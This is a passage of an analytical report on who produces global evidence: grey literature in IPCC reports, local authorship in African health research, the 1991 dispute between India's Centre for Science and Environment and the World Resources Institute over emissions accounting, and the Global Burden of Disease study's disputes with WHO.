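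Such reports, known as grey literature, made up 4 per cent of Working Group I's references. The objection about standards is stronger for them. AR4 said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date taken from a report by the conservation group WWF, and the IPCC expressed regret for the error in 2010. But the IPCC's rules already required authors to check such sources, so the mistake is better evidence for enforcing the rules than for banning grey literature. A ministry's crop records may also be the only measurements that exist. Authors can cite them and give the finding a low confidence rating, which is more informative for governments than omitting it.

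Looser rules on sources may not be enough to bring Indigenous knowledge into IPCC reports. The London policy institute IIED (2026) argues that the IPCC's reliance on peer-reviewed work excludes knowledge that communities hold collectively and pass on by word of mouth. It also points out that the IPCC's commitment to open data can conflict with a community's right to decide who may use its knowledge. Some communities may therefore choose to keep some of their knowledge out of the reports.

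None of this helps where nobody took measurements or did the research. Funders could commission regional studies. In a place like West Siberia, which has good records but few attribution studies, these could produce results within a few years. Around Lake Kivu, a station installed today would need decades to produce a useful trend, so recovering old or inaccessible records would be quicker. Commissioned papers could go through ordinary peer review, which answers the objection about standards. The IPCC would have a conflict of interest if it commissioned studies that it later assessed, but separate funders would avoid this.

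Research to fill these gaps would need to start early. The IPCC's Working Group I accepted no papers after 31 January 2021 for its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), and 2 per cent of its references date from that month, as researchers hurried to meet the deadline. *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact* suggests using evidence maps when the IPCC plans its reports, which would show funders the gaps years before the cut-off. The planning stage for AR7 has passed, so new regional research would mostly serve the eighth assessment.

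## Counts of authorship in global health research done in poorer countries

Parachute research is research done in a poorer country by outsiders who give local scientists little role, credit or benefit. The easiest sign of it to count is a paper with no local author, and health researchers have counted such papers more closely than climate researchers have. They can also count how often local scientists were in charge, because the first author of a medical paper normally led the work and the last author normally supervised it.

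### Ebola antibodies in Liberia

Four papers reported Ebola antibodies in Liberians, and none had a Liberian author. In the first, published in 1982, three German virologists tested blood taken from 433 Liberians in 1978 and 1979. They found antibodies in 26 people, or 6 per cent, and advised staff in Liberian health centres to be ready for cases and for infections spreading inside hospitals. The other three, from 1986, found antibodies in 10.6 to 14 per cent of people sampled in north-western Liberia.

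Bernice Dahn, the chief medical officer of Liberia's health ministry, and two colleagues came across the 1982 paper in 2015 while drafting the country's Ebola recovery plan. By then the epidemic had killed more than 10,000 people in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. The three wrote in The New York Times that, to their knowledge, no senior official in the ministry had ever heard of the findings. Downloading one of the papers cost $45, about half a week's salary for a Liberian doctor.

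A Liberian co-author might have brought the warning to Liberia, but other things went wrong too. The Pasteur Institute published the journal that carried the 1982 paper, yet it reported in April 2014 that nobody had considered the region a home of the virus. Public health laboratories in Liberia and Sierra Leone had stopped working after years of civil conflict. In Guinea, according to The Conversation's *Africa's missing Ebola outbreaks*, doctors first suspected Lassa fever, a common disease with similar symptoms, and nobody ordered an Ebola test until mid-March 2014.

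The warning was also less certain than it looks in hindsight. CIDRAP's *1982 study suggested Ebola was in Liberia then* notes that the virologists had some doubt about whether their test reacted only to Ebola. Later work supports the warning, though. Infection Control Today's *Ebola virus may have been present* describes a study of patients in eastern Sierra Leone between 2011 and 2014, in which 22 per cent of those who had a severe fever but tested negative for Lassa carried Ebola antibodies.

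### Papers without a local author

In *Where there is no local author*, Rees, Ali and colleagues (2021) searched PubMed, the main index of medical journals, for original research done in sub-Saharan Africa and published from 2014 to 2018. They used software to compare the countries studied with the countries where the authors worked. Of 32,061 papers, 14.8 per cent had no author from a country studied, and the share barely changed over the five years. The share was 7.3 per cent for research in South Africa and 75.1 per cent for research in Somalia.

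Small teams left out local scientists most often. A quarter of papers with fewer than five authors had no local author, compared with 7 per cent of papers with more than ten. Longer author lists have more room for local scientists, but Rees and colleagues suspect that some are included only as tokens. Even among papers with more than 20 authors, 41 per cent had author lists on which local scientists made up a quarter or less. Of the studies covering several African countries, 37 per cent had no author from any of those countries.

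An earlier count, which Rees and colleagues set out to extend, covered 7,100 PubMed papers from 2014 to 2016, each about health in a single sub-Saharan country. Scientists working in that country made up 54 per cent of all authors, 53 per cent of first authors and 46 per cent of last authors. These averages include many papers that local teams wrote without partners from North America, Europe or the rest of Africa. Excluding those papers, roughly a third of first authors were local. The share was 23 per cent when the only partners came from one of 20 American universities with highly ranked public health schools, and 65 per cent when the only partners came from other African countries.

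However, of the 303 papers whose only partners came from elsewhere in Africa, 23 per cent had no local author, the highest share for any kind of partner. The differences between kinds of partner on this measure were no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded papers with a single author. The low figure for American universities is also hard to interpret, because they may take on larger and more technical projects, which might not have had a local leader with another partner either.

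In research on climate and health, African co-authorship also varied with the lead author's continent. *Climate change and health in the Sahel* (2024) reviewed studies of the dry belt south of the Sahara and found African co-authors on 63 per cent of the papers led from Europe but only 12 per cent of those led from North America.

### Why the published figures differ

The largest count is much more favourable. Dimitris, Gittings and King (2021), in *How global is global health research?*, analysed 786,779 health-journal papers from 2000 to 2017 that named a low- or middle-income country in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 86 per cent had at least one author from such a country and 77 per cent had a first author from one. Among papers about low-income countries, only 37 per cent had a first author from a low-income country.

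The table shows these results alongside the African counts, including the one in *Who is telling the story?*, where Mbaye, Gebeyehu and colleagues examined research on six infectious diseases.

| Papers counted | Where a "local" author works | Any local author | Local first author | Local last author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 786,779 on low- and middle-income countries, 2000–17 (Dimitris and colleagues) | Any low- or middle-income country | 86% | 77% | 71% |
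| 100,687 of these, on low-income countries | Any low-income country | 59% | 37% | 29% |
| 7,100 on single sub-Saharan countries, 2014–16 | The country studied | 87% | 53% | 46% |
| 32,061 on sub-Saharan Africa, 2014–18 (Rees and colleagues) | A country studied | 85% | not counted | not counted |
| Papers on six infectious diseases in Africa, 1980–2016 (Mbaye and colleagues) | Any African country | 94% | 50% | 41% |

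A study can have a local author without being led by one. In a small sample of 36 studies done in low- and middle-income countries, reported in *Ethical Principles and Practices in HIV Acquisition Research in Humanitarian Crises* (2026), 33 had an author from such a country, but 24 had a first author based in a rich country.

The choice of countries affects the counts just as much. China, India and Brazil, which have large research systems of their own, account for about a third of the papers that Dimitris and colleagues analysed. China alone appears in more papers than all the low-income countries combined.

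The two counts also cover different types of paper. Rees and colleagues excluded reviews, editorials and commentaries, which people can write without fieldwork, while Dimitris and colleagues included every type. This probably explains much of the gap between the 85 per cent of African papers with a local author in one count and the 59 per cent for low-income countries in the other.

Published papers have mixed up these figures. *Global health collaborative research* (2023) gives 86 per cent as the share of papers with a first author from a low- or middle-income country. *Systematic review and bibliometric analysis of African anesthesia and critical care medicine* (2021) gives 23 per cent as the share of local first authors across all 7,100 African papers, but that figure applies only to papers with partners from leading American universities.

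### Changes over time

Dimitris and colleagues found that the share of papers on low-income countries with any author from a low-income country grew by 0.88 percentage points a year. The shares with a first or last author from one, the leading places on an author list, grew less than half as fast, by 0.42 and 0.34 points a year. For papers on lower-middle-income countries, the three shares grew at nearly the same rate.

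The share of papers without local authors has probably fallen less than Rees and colleagues suggest. They describe a dramatic fall, from 70 per cent in a study of 1999–2000 to 14.8 per cent in their own. But the older study covered the least developed countries, while South Africa, where local authors are rarely missing, supplied about a sixth of the papers in theirs.

Newer counts give mixed results. In *Authorship and citation inequities in high-impact emergency medicine journals*, Cakmak and Sarbay (2026) examined 23,379 papers published in 20 leading journals from 2020 to 2024. Only 81 of them, or 0.3 per cent, had a first author from a low-income country. Cakmak and Sarbay report no significant change over time, although the number rose from 4 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 21 in 2024, so whether there was an increase depends heavily on the low figure for 2020. Most of the papers they examined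 are not about poor countries, so the count measures who gets into the field's leading journals and not how often foreigners do research in a poor country without local colleagues. The ranking they used to choose the journals also left out the *African Journal of Emergency Medicine*.

Cancer trials come closer to parachute research. *Assessing patterns of authorship of low- and middle-income countries* (Payedimarri, Mouhssine and colleagues, 2025) covers 302 papers from industry-sponsored trials of medicines for breast, lung and colon cancer that recruited patients in middle-income countries. Of these papers, 37 per cent had no author from a middle-income country and 14 per cent had a first author from one. The papers came out between 2005 and 2022, so they provide little evidence about recent practice.

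The figure is even higher in surgery. Edge and Buccimazza (2025), in *Global surgery research*, cite a review of more than 2,000 papers, of which 45.6 per cent had no author from the country where the study was done.

Other counts show signs of improvement. Tanwar and Kumar (2026), in *Publishing Without Borders*, report on a count of 588,000 papers about infectious disease. Teams based entirely in low- and middle-income countries wrote about 5 per cent of them before 2000 and 21 per cent in the most recent five years. China, India and Brazil may account for much of that rise, as they do for the high averages in the largest count. In some kinds of research, local leadership is already normal. *Measuring health-related quality of life in Africa* (2026) found that 80 per cent of first authors in 40 studies worked at African institutions. The studies tested questionnaires for use with African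 patients, which is hard without knowing the local languages.

### Credit, control and the division of labour

An author's place in a paper's author list is a fair measure of career credit. *Advancing Equity for Global Health Author Teams within the Publishing Ecosystem* (2026) notes that universities use it when deciding promotions and that it affects pay in some countries, including China. It probably also affects who writes global assessments, since a scientist who has run field sites for years without leading a paper has less to show the people who select authors.

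Authorship counts are a poorer measure of whether the credit was deserved. Gift authorship, naming someone who contributed little, makes a partnership look fairer than it was. Leaving out someone who did the work has the opposite effect, and neither shows up in a count of affiliations. The usual rules for medical journals can also exclude people, because they require authors to help write or revise the paper. A Malawian doctor who designed the fieldwork may not qualify if her English is weak. Some journals now insist on a local name, which could encourage gift authorship.

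It is even harder to tell from a list of names who controlled the research. A local first author may have written up a study whose question was chosen by a foreign funder. In industry trials, the company has a large say over who becomes an author, whatever country the doctors work in.

*Bibliometric analysis of authorship patterns in publications from a research group* (Shambe, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) covers 882 papers on work in low- and middle-income countries by a group of epidemiologists and statisticians at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Scientists with posts only in such countries made up 43 per cent of all authors but 27 per cent of first authors and 14 per cent of last authors. Many scientists have posts in two countries. Those with posts in both a richer and a poorer country were 2.8 times as likely as those with posts only in rich countries to be first author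 rather than a middle author.

As with IPCC authors, place of work does not reveal nationality. Someone with two posts might be a Ugandan professor with an honorary post in London or a British scientist who has moved to Uganda. Dimitris and colleagues counted anyone with a post in a poorer country as belonging there, while Payedimarri and colleagues assigned people with two posts to the rich country. The 7,100-paper count also assigned them to the rich country, but its trends held when the researchers reversed the rule.

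Some papers lack local authors because of a real division of labour. A statistician in Toronto who reanalyses published malaria figures from 20 countries does not obviously need 20 local co-authors, and this may explain part of the high figure for studies of several countries. Disease modelling is similar. *African based researchers' output on models for the transmission dynamics* (2021) identified many studies that used African data, most of them without an African author. There are also few researchers in Africa to work with. Shambe and colleagues cite an estimate of 198 per million people, against about 4,000 in Britain and the United States.

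This argument works less well where the research needed local staff. In the cancer trials, doctors in middle-income countries recruited and treated patients. Of the 111 papers with no author from these countries, only ten acknowledged local researchers, and none did so by name. Two of the 111 came from trials held entirely in middle-income countries, one in Ukraine and one in Turkey. The division of labour also depends on earlier decisions about money and training. If local staff only collect data, few will learn to design a study.

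### Local leadership and the quality of research

There is little evidence that local leadership produces better research. Cakmak and Sarbay compared citations per year, adjusting for the type of study, funding and other factors. Papers with a first author from a low-income country received about as many citations as papers from rich countries, but with only 81 such papers, the true difference could be almost one citation a year in either direction. Papers from lower-middle-income countries received 0.79 fewer citations a year than papers from rich countries. Papers from poorer countries that reach a leading journal despite little funding may also be unusually good, so the comparison is weak evidence about local research in general.

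In the 7,100-paper count, however, local authors working alone wrote 61 per cent of the papers in journals without an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) and 5 per cent of those in the most cited journals. This doesn't establish that their work was worse. Prestigious journals favour large trials, which need large grants, and many charge authors fees. Citations and prestige also reflect what other academics read, so a paper that changed treatment in Malawi might score badly on both.

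Edge and Buccimazza give examples of research in poorer countries that changed practice. Surgeons in Cape Town showed that people with HIV could donate kidneys to patients who also had the virus, which mattered in South Africa because so many people there are infected. Transplant surgeons now consider this standard practice. Studies of hernia repair found that cheap mosquito netting worked no worse than commercial mesh. Many surgeons in poorer countries adopted the netting, while those in rich countries mostly kept using the more expensive mesh. These cases make it plausible that local researchers ask more useful questions. However, Edge and Buccimazza chose them as successes, and research done in a poorer country does not always have a local leader.

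None of these counts measured whether a health ministry used the results. A better test would compare studies of the same disease in the same country, with similar budgets, to see whether national treatment guidelines cite the locally led ones more often. The Liberian case suggests measuring delay as well, because a simple tally would count a finding as used even if officials discovered it 33 years later.

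## A case history of the 1991 dispute over national greenhouse gas accounts

Researchers in poorer countries can challenge a global report they did not help write, as long as they can redo its calculations. Two Indian environmentalists did this in 1991, in a dispute over how much each country contributes to global warming.

*World Resources 1990-91*, a reference book with data on 146 countries, ranked nations by their greenhouse gas emissions. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a private research group in Washington, prepared it with the UN's environment and development programmes. WRI calculated that developing countries were responsible for 47 per cent of the greenhouse gases building up in the atmosphere, and placed Brazil, China and India among the five largest contributors. Governments were about to negotiate a climate treaty, so the ranking could affect who would have to cut emissions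 and who would pay.

Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain worked at the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a research and campaigning group in Delhi. Their 25-page reply, *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), called the ranking "environmental colonialism". They doubted much of WRI's data but used it, and changed only how the calculation treats the gases that nature removes.

### Two ways to share the sinks

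Oceans, soils and forests take up much of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and chemical reactions in the air destroy most of the methane. Scientists call these processes sinks. WRI's figures put human emissions of carbon dioxide at 31.1 billion tonnes a year. Sinks absorbed 17.5 billion tonnes of this, and 13.6 billion stayed in the air. Anyone who blames countries for the remainder must first decide whose emissions the sinks absorbed. No measurement can settle this, because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere.

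Suppose country A has 100 people and emits 80 units, country B has 400 people and emits 20, and the sinks absorb 50. WRI shared the sinks in proportion to emissions, so each country gets credit for half of what it emits. That leaves A responsible for 40 units and B for 10. Agarwal and Narain shared the sinks by population. A has a fifth of the people, so it gets a credit of 10 and is left with 70. B gets a credit of 40 and emits only 20, so it is 20 below its allowance.

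However, only 50 units stay in the air, while A's excess is 70. Agarwal and Narain closed this gap by giving unused allowances to the countries that had exceeded theirs. In the example, A receives B's spare 20 and is then responsible for all 50 units.

The table applies both rules to carbon dioxide, in millions of tonnes a year. The figures come from the pamphlet's emissions and population data. Some are calculated, and all are rounded.

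| Country | Emissions | Left in the air if sinks are shared by emissions (WRI) | Allowance if sinks are shared by population (CSE) | Emissions compared with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,500 | 1,980 | 830 | 3,670 above |
| China | 2,190 | 960 | 3,770 | 1,580 below |
| India | 1,080 | 480 | 2,830 | 1,750 below |

Agarwal and Narain did the same for methane, passed on the unused allowances, and added chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that have no natural sink. The US total rose from 1,000 million tonnes of carbon equivalent under WRI's method to 1,532 million. China's fell from 380 million to 35 million, and India's from 230 million to 0.7 million, all of it CFCs. The US share of the world total rose from 17 to 27 per cent, while China's fell from 6.4 to 0.6 per cent and India's from 3.9 to 0.01 per cent.

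The population rule mainly helps countries with low emissions per person, so it did not favour every poor country or penalise every rich one. France, Japan and Britain came out lower than under WRI's method, while Brazil, Laos and Côte d'Ivoire came out higher because the data showed heavy deforestation relative to their populations.

Subtracting the allowance also produces some extreme comparisons. Agarwal and Narain wrote that one American was equal to 8,150 Indians in net emissions. The ratio is so large only because the subtraction leaves India with almost no net emissions. Dividing WRI's own totals by population gives about 15 to one, which is enough to support counting per person without changing how the sinks are treated.

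### Errors in the data and a choice about fairness

The pamphlet's criticisms of the data concern facts that better measurement could settle. The clearest example is Brazil's deforestation. WRI calculated Brazil's emissions from a satellite estimate that the country had cleared 8 million hectares of Amazon forest in 1987, and presented that figure in a table for the 1980s as though it were typical. But 1987 was the last year landholders could get tax credits for clearing forest. The same researcher estimated 4.8 million hectares for 1988 and less than 2.5 million for 1989. WRI had itself accepted an average of about 2.3 million for the decade.

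For India, WRI assumed a loss of 1.5 million hectares of forest a year, a rate from the 1970s. The government's Forest Survey put the annual loss in the 1980s at 47,500 hectares, although Agarwal and Narain conceded that this might be too low. WRI also estimated that India's rice fields emitted 18 million tonnes of methane a year, by extrapolating from measurements in Italy. Preliminary Indian measurements suggested 3 to 9 million. The IPCC's range of 7 to 49 million better reflected the uncertainty.

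Correcting these errors would have changed the results much less than the new rule for sharing sinks did. Under WRI's method, replacing both Indian estimates with Agarwal and Narain's preferred figures would reduce India's total from 230 million tonnes to roughly 130 million. Sharing the sinks by population reduced it to nearly zero with WRI's data unchanged. For developing countries as a group, correcting Brazil's deforestation alone lowers their share from 47 to about 44 per cent. The population rule alone lowers it to 33 per cent, and both changes together lower it to 21 per cent.

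The choice of rule is an ethical question that better data would not settle. Agarwal and Narain argued that people should have equal shares of the sinks because the sinks belong to everyone. WRI's rule gives the largest credit to whoever pollutes most. A defender could reply that the rule only describes what happens, since sinks absorb the same fraction of every country's gas. That is reasonable as physics, but WRI used the result to assign responsibility, which requires a reason why past users of a shared resource should keep the largest share.

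Agarwal and Narain also made a moral argument that their calculations did not reflect. They distinguished the "survival emissions" of the poor, such as methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field or plough cattle, from the "luxury emissions" of the rich, such as exhaust from large cars. Counting by population does not separate the two, so a wealthy driver in Delhi benefits from the low emissions of millions of poor villagers, although Agarwal himself counted New Delhi's cars as luxuries, according to Garton (1991), in *Greenhouse*. Separating survival from luxury emissions would require data on how people within each country live and a decision about which emissions count as necessary.

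### The Institute's case and the response of other researchers

WRI had argued much of its case before the pamphlet appeared. Its president, James Gustave Speth, accepted that industrial nations were largely responsible for the problem and had the most money to address it, but he warned that pressing the point too far "could lead to a tragic stalemate". He calculated that world emissions would rise by 28 per cent if China and India merely reached the global average per person. That potential increase is a good reason to include both countries in an agreement, but it does not make them responsible for gases already in the air.

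WRI's researchers also defended their index on technical grounds. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but disappears sooner, so comparing them depends on how many years ahead one looks. The researchers thought this dependence weakened indices based on future warming. Contributors to a United Nations University book replied that every index involves choosing a time period, and that it is better to make that choice openly.

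In 1992, the journal *Global Environmental Change* asked outside experts to comment. Jodha (1992), in *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, sided largely with CSE and added that scientists from the South could not take part effectively without the data and methods available to analysts in the North. Daniel Théry, a French researcher, wanted WRI to drop the index altogether in a comment published alongside. The index relied on each year's rise in methane, so it could not be calculated for years such as 1974 to 1978, when methane in the air fell.

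Others were less convinced. Harold Brookfield, an Australian geographer, thought the North should bear most of the burden but that population had nothing to do with natural sinks. He also objected that the pamphlet in effect gave populous countries a licence to pollute more. Zhao Songqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences accepted the distinction between survival and luxury emissions but found "environmental colonialism" too strong a term.

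Pachauri, Gupta and Mehra (1992) made a more technical assessment in *A reappraisal of WRI's estimates of greenhouse gas emissions*. They objected that WRI had shared out the sinks without regard to equity, ignored how long each gas stays in the air, and relied on outdated data. They recalculated national shares using newer figures for India and Brazil and the IPCC's method of comparing gases. They concluded that counting only current emissions is biased against countries that industrialised late. The reappraisal supports CSE's main criticisms, but it was not fully independent, because Rajendra Pachauri, who later chaired the IPCC, had commented on the pamphlet before it was published.

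WRI's estimate was also high compared with other ways of counting. Subak, in *Assessing emissions*, compared five approaches and found that the developing countries' share ran from 14 to 48 per cent:

| What is counted | Developing countries' share |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from energy since 1860 | 14% |
| Carbon dioxide from energy and land clearance since 1860 | 20–32% |
| Current carbon dioxide from energy | 28% |
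| The same, plus carbon dioxide from deforestation and methane from energy and landfills | 43% |
| All main gases and sources, current | 43–48% |

The approaches that assign the largest share of emissions to developing countries also use the least reliable data. Subak put the uncertainty in current world emissions at about 5 per cent for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, 50 per cent for land use and 80 per cent for methane from rice. WRI's "nearly half" was a possible answer, but it required counting the uncertain sources and leaving out past emissions.

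### Why sinks are not a fixed allowance

CSE's calculation treats the sinks as a fixed capacity, but the United Nations University's *Carbon sinks and responsibility indices* points out that they change as concentrations change. Some grow as gases build up, while others may shrink. Before people began burning fossil fuels, natural sources and sinks were roughly in balance, so there was almost no spare capacity to divide. Much of the sink that Agarwal and Narain divided existed because earlier emissions had raised concentrations. Even if every country kept within its allowance, the sinks might still change size, so those emissions might not remain harmless.

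The size of the sinks also depended on the data that CSE had criticised. WRI calculated the carbon that sinks absorb as emissions minus what stayed in the air, so if it overstated deforestation, it also overstated the sinks and every country's allowance. The IPCC's estimates at the time implied sinks of about 3.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with 4.8 billion on WRI's figures. At the lower figure, India and China would still have been within their allowances. But Agarwal and Narain's claim that India could double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the climate would no longer have held, because the doubled emissions would have slightly exceeded India's share.

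These problems make the allowances unreliable, but they do not refute the argument for equal shares. The book's contributors kept that principle and left sinks out. They recommended counting each country's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1950 and adjusting for population, because the records were good and this avoided deciding who owned a forest's uptake. For example, if northern forests were absorbing the carbon that scientists could not then account for, rich countries might claim credit for it, and poor countries might answer that those forests were regrowing after earlier clearance.

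The choice of measure still mattered a great deal. According to the United Nations University book, United States emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement were 8 times India's at the national level in 1986, 27 times India's per person, and 55 times India's per person when past emissions are included.

### What changed afterwards

Later accounts usually offered several measures instead of a single index of blame. By 2004 WRI was running a public database, the Climate Analysis Indicators Tool, which the Pew Center on Global Climate Change (2004) used to compare countries. It listed total, per-person and cumulative emissions separately, as well as emissions from land use. The US Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* later used WRI's data to examine per-person emissions as one alternative to national targets. These accounts were much closer to what WRI's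 critics had wanted, but several critics had asked for the change, and nothing shows that CSE's pamphlet caused it.

The idea of equal rights to the atmosphere predated the dispute. The United Nations University book credits it to Michael Grubb's 1989 work. That same year, Kirk Smith proposed a "natural debt" based on past emissions, and a study for the Dutch government divided a global carbon budget by population. Agarwal and Narain cited the Dutch study at length and complained that the media had ignored it. They added a simple calculation that applied the principle to the sinks and reversed a prominent ranking.

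The negotiations did not produce the system CSE wanted, in which countries would have tradable quotas in proportion to population and pay fines for emissions beyond what the sinks could absorb. At CSE's suggested prices, India would have received $8.3 billion a year, while the United States would have paid $6.3 billion for other countries' unused quotas and $38.3 billion in fines. The 1992 climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol treated developed and developing countries differently, but targets were generally percentages of past emissions, which let high emitters start from a high level. After Kyoto, CSE still objected that trading on this basis would "freeze inequity in emissions" (quoted by Cummings in *Response*).

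The size of the cuts helps explain why rich countries did not accept equal shares. According to the United Nations University book, if world emissions were held at their 1988 level, equal shares in 2050 would require the United States to cut its emissions by 89 per cent and Europe and Japan by 75 per cent. China could keep its emissions unchanged and India could triple them.

### How an outside institution could answer

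CSE could respond within months because it had its own analysts and library. A small team calculated and checked the tables, and scientists at other Indian institutions commented on the text. WRI had published its figures country by country, so CSE could test a different rule without new measurements. Challenging the rice estimate was harder, and depended on Indian scientists measuring methane in Indian fields.

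Official channels had not produced a correction. Agarwal and Narain complained that India's environment ministry had kept silent, and that state television had broadcast WRI's Washington press conference without asking Indian scientists about the data. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian head of the UN's environment programme, was one of the officials who signed the report, so the involvement of a senior figure from the South had not prevented the problem either.

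The dispute is weaker evidence about who should write IPCC assessments, because CSE attacked a WRI book rather than an IPCC report. The book did not go through the IPCC's government review, and CSE's critics and allies both used IPCC estimates. Similar arguments later arose within the IPCC, but there Southern experts could object as authors and reviewers. In 1991 CSE had no such role, and its influence depended on publishing a calculation that others could check.

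## A case history of the Global Burden of Disease study

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) estimates how many people each disease and injury kills or disables in every country. It is global health's closest counterpart to an IPCC assessment, but its central team produces its own numbers instead of only assessing published work. That team works at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), part of the University of Washington in Seattle. Few outsiders could redo the GBD's calculations as Agarwal and Narain could redo WRI's.

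The World Bank commissioned the first study in 1992. Christopher Murray at Harvard and Alan Lopez at the World Health Organization (WHO) led it, and estimated the effects of more than 100 conditions in eight world regions. *Global Burden of Disease 2023* (Bhutta, 2025) reports that the latest round, GBD 2023, covers 204 countries and territories and 660 areas within them. The study's main unit is the disability-adjusted life year. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, weighted by severity, so a health ministry can compare the harm from malaria with the harm from back pain.

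### Estimating deaths without death records

In many poorer countries most people die at home, and no doctor certifies the cause. Researchers sometimes infer a cause by asking relatives about the dead person's symptoms, a method called verbal autopsy, but these surveys cover few places.

IHME fills such gaps with data from elsewhere. *Global, regional, and national age-sex specific mortality for 264 causes of death*, part of GBD 2016, describes the main model. For each cause, the team fits many candidate models that relate recorded deaths to covariates (measurable characteristics such as income, schooling or smoking rates). It tests each candidate on data withheld from it, then combines the candidates, giving the most weight to the best predictors. IHME can then estimate lung cancer deaths in a country with no recorded ones, using the country's smoking rate, its income and the deaths recorded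 in other countries.

The check works only where there are data to withhold, so a model that passes may still predict deaths badly in countries that do not record them. *Global, regional, and national life expectancy, all-cause mortality, and cause-specific mortality*, from GBD 2015, acknowledges that sparse data severely limited the tests for some causes.

This can matter a great deal, as in Papua New Guinea, where the GBD attributed 23 per cent of male deaths and 29 per cent of female deaths to infections, childbirth, newborn conditions and malnutrition. Kitur, Adair and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the pattern of causes of death in Papua New Guinea*, put the shares at 41 and 49 per cent. Urarang Kitur works in the country's health department, and one of her co-authors was Lopez, the GBD's co-founder. They think the GBD relied too heavily on data from Fiji, Tonga and Samoa, where chronic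 diseases cause a larger share of deaths.

Kitur and colleagues averaged the results of two methods. One used about 38,000 deaths in hospitals and health centres and verbal autopsies from four sites, and gave roughly 48 per cent for men and 52 per cent for women. The other applied statistical relationships from GBD data to the team's own estimates of the country's death rates, and still gave about 35 and 47 per cent. Data from neighbouring countries may therefore not explain the whole gap. Part of the difference for women may also arise because the team counted cervical cancer as an infection, while the GBD groups it with other cancers. Four sites are few for a whole country, and the team could not calculate a margin of error. But with local evidence, both methods gave results that differed from the GBD's in the same direction.

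An official in Port Moresby who doubted the GBD's figure would struggle to find out where it came from. Colin Mathers explains in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization* (2020) that rerunning the models takes more computing power and staff than most health authorities have. IHME also corrects the raw data for known biases, fills in missing values and weights sources by quality, and it does not fully document these steps. It usually keeps the resulting datasets private, saying that some of the data are confidential. According to Mathers, it also refused to give UN analysts the data that were not confidential.

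### The split with the World Health Organization

Mathers ran WHO's disease estimates from 2002 to 2018, so his history is one side's account. Murray worked at WHO until 2003, then argued that an independent body should produce health statistics, because WHO's departments were judging their own programmes and governments were pressing WHO to accept flattering data. In 2007 the Gates Foundation funded such a body, IHME, with a $105 million grant.

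WHO joined IHME's first study, GBD 2010. The study's scientific core team originally had 15 members, nine of them from outside IHME. Around 2011 and 2012, five of those nine left because IHME would not share the primary data with them or include them in crucial decisions about methods. WHO staff declined to be named as authors of results they could not examine.

The table shows some of the differences that followed. It draws on Mathers and on Tichenor and Sridhar (2020), in *Metric partnerships*.

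| Estimate | IHME | WHO or other UN bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria deaths, 2010 | 1,238,000 | 655,000 |
| Malaria deaths at age five and over, 2010 | 524,000 | 91,700 |
| Pneumonia deaths under age five, 2010 | 850,000 | 1.4 million |
| Deaths from all causes at ages 5 to 14, 2010 | 817,000 | 1.44 million |
| Maternal deaths, 2008 | 342,900 | 358,000 |
| Births, 2016 | 129 million | 138 million |

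People aged five and over accounted for about three-quarters of the malaria gap. A WHO expert meeting traced this to how IHME interpreted verbal autopsies, in which a fever of unknown cause may or may not be malaria. *Why They Are Different* reports that IHME's next round estimated 855,000 malaria deaths, though that total may be for a later year. Without reliable death records, nobody could tell which of the 2010 figures was more accurate.

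Tichenor and Sridhar suggest that the Gates Foundation's commitment to eradicating malaria may have influenced IHME's higher malaria estimate. They offer no direct evidence. The foundation was also particularly concerned with childhood diseases that vaccines prevent, yet IHME's estimate of pneumonia deaths was far below WHO's, which counts against their suggestion.

In other cases IHME was probably wrong. Later analyses of survey data put deaths at ages 5 to 14 much closer to the UN figure. IHME also estimated that fewer than 200,000 children had tuberculosis in 2013, although countries had reported about 350,000 cases to WHO the year before. Outside experts with full access might have caught both errors before publication.

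WHO's numbers had problems too. Mathers admits that WHO departments sometimes interpreted data to make progress look better, or to make a disease look worse and more deserving of money, and had to revise the results before release. He recalls that senior management once gave way to a government over a figure WHO could not fully defend, which it had taken from IHME for a country without data.

National researchers and officials objected too. *In the eye of the beholder* describes how they struggled to reconcile the GBD 2010 estimates with what they knew of their own countries, and how the argument moved from data sources to who had the right to make such estimates. Tichenor and Sridhar cite health workers at a hospital in Malawi who could not believe the international figures for maternal deaths were so low, given how often they saw families in mourning. A hospital that receives the most difficult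 births may give a misleading picture of the country, but the staff had no practical way to tell whether they or the model was wrong.

### What the collaborators can change

IHME's main answer to such criticism has been a network of outside collaborators, which now has more than 17,000 members in 167 countries. Members can supply data, comment on sources, methods and results, and revise the papers. They contributed 2,842 of the 68,781 sources used in GBD 2017, or about 4 per cent. Their share of the useful information may have been larger, since one good survey from a country without records can add more than many duplicates from Europe.

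Collaborators have much less control over the model. The GBD 2023 paper *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* lists only the corresponding and senior authors as having had full access to all the data and final responsibility for submitting the paper. Journals often use that wording, but Mathers also writes that IHME does most of the analysis centrally and keeps control of analytic decisions. These papers would score highly on a count of local authors, like those used to measure parachute research, but such a count doesn't measure control over the analysis. A public record of collaborators' comments and IHME's replies, like the one the IPCC publishes for its drafts, would show how often a local objection changed an estimate.

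WHO, by contrast, usually gives governments a month to comment on its country estimates and supply better data before it publishes them. Every country can respond, but the people most likely to do so are officials whose own performance the figures measure.

### The reporting guidelines

In 2014 a WHO advisory group that included IHME set up a working group on how to report health estimates. In 2016 the working group published the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), a checklist of 18 items. *Global estimates of country health indicators* explains that producers must disclose which data they used, make the data available to others, and say how to get the computer code.

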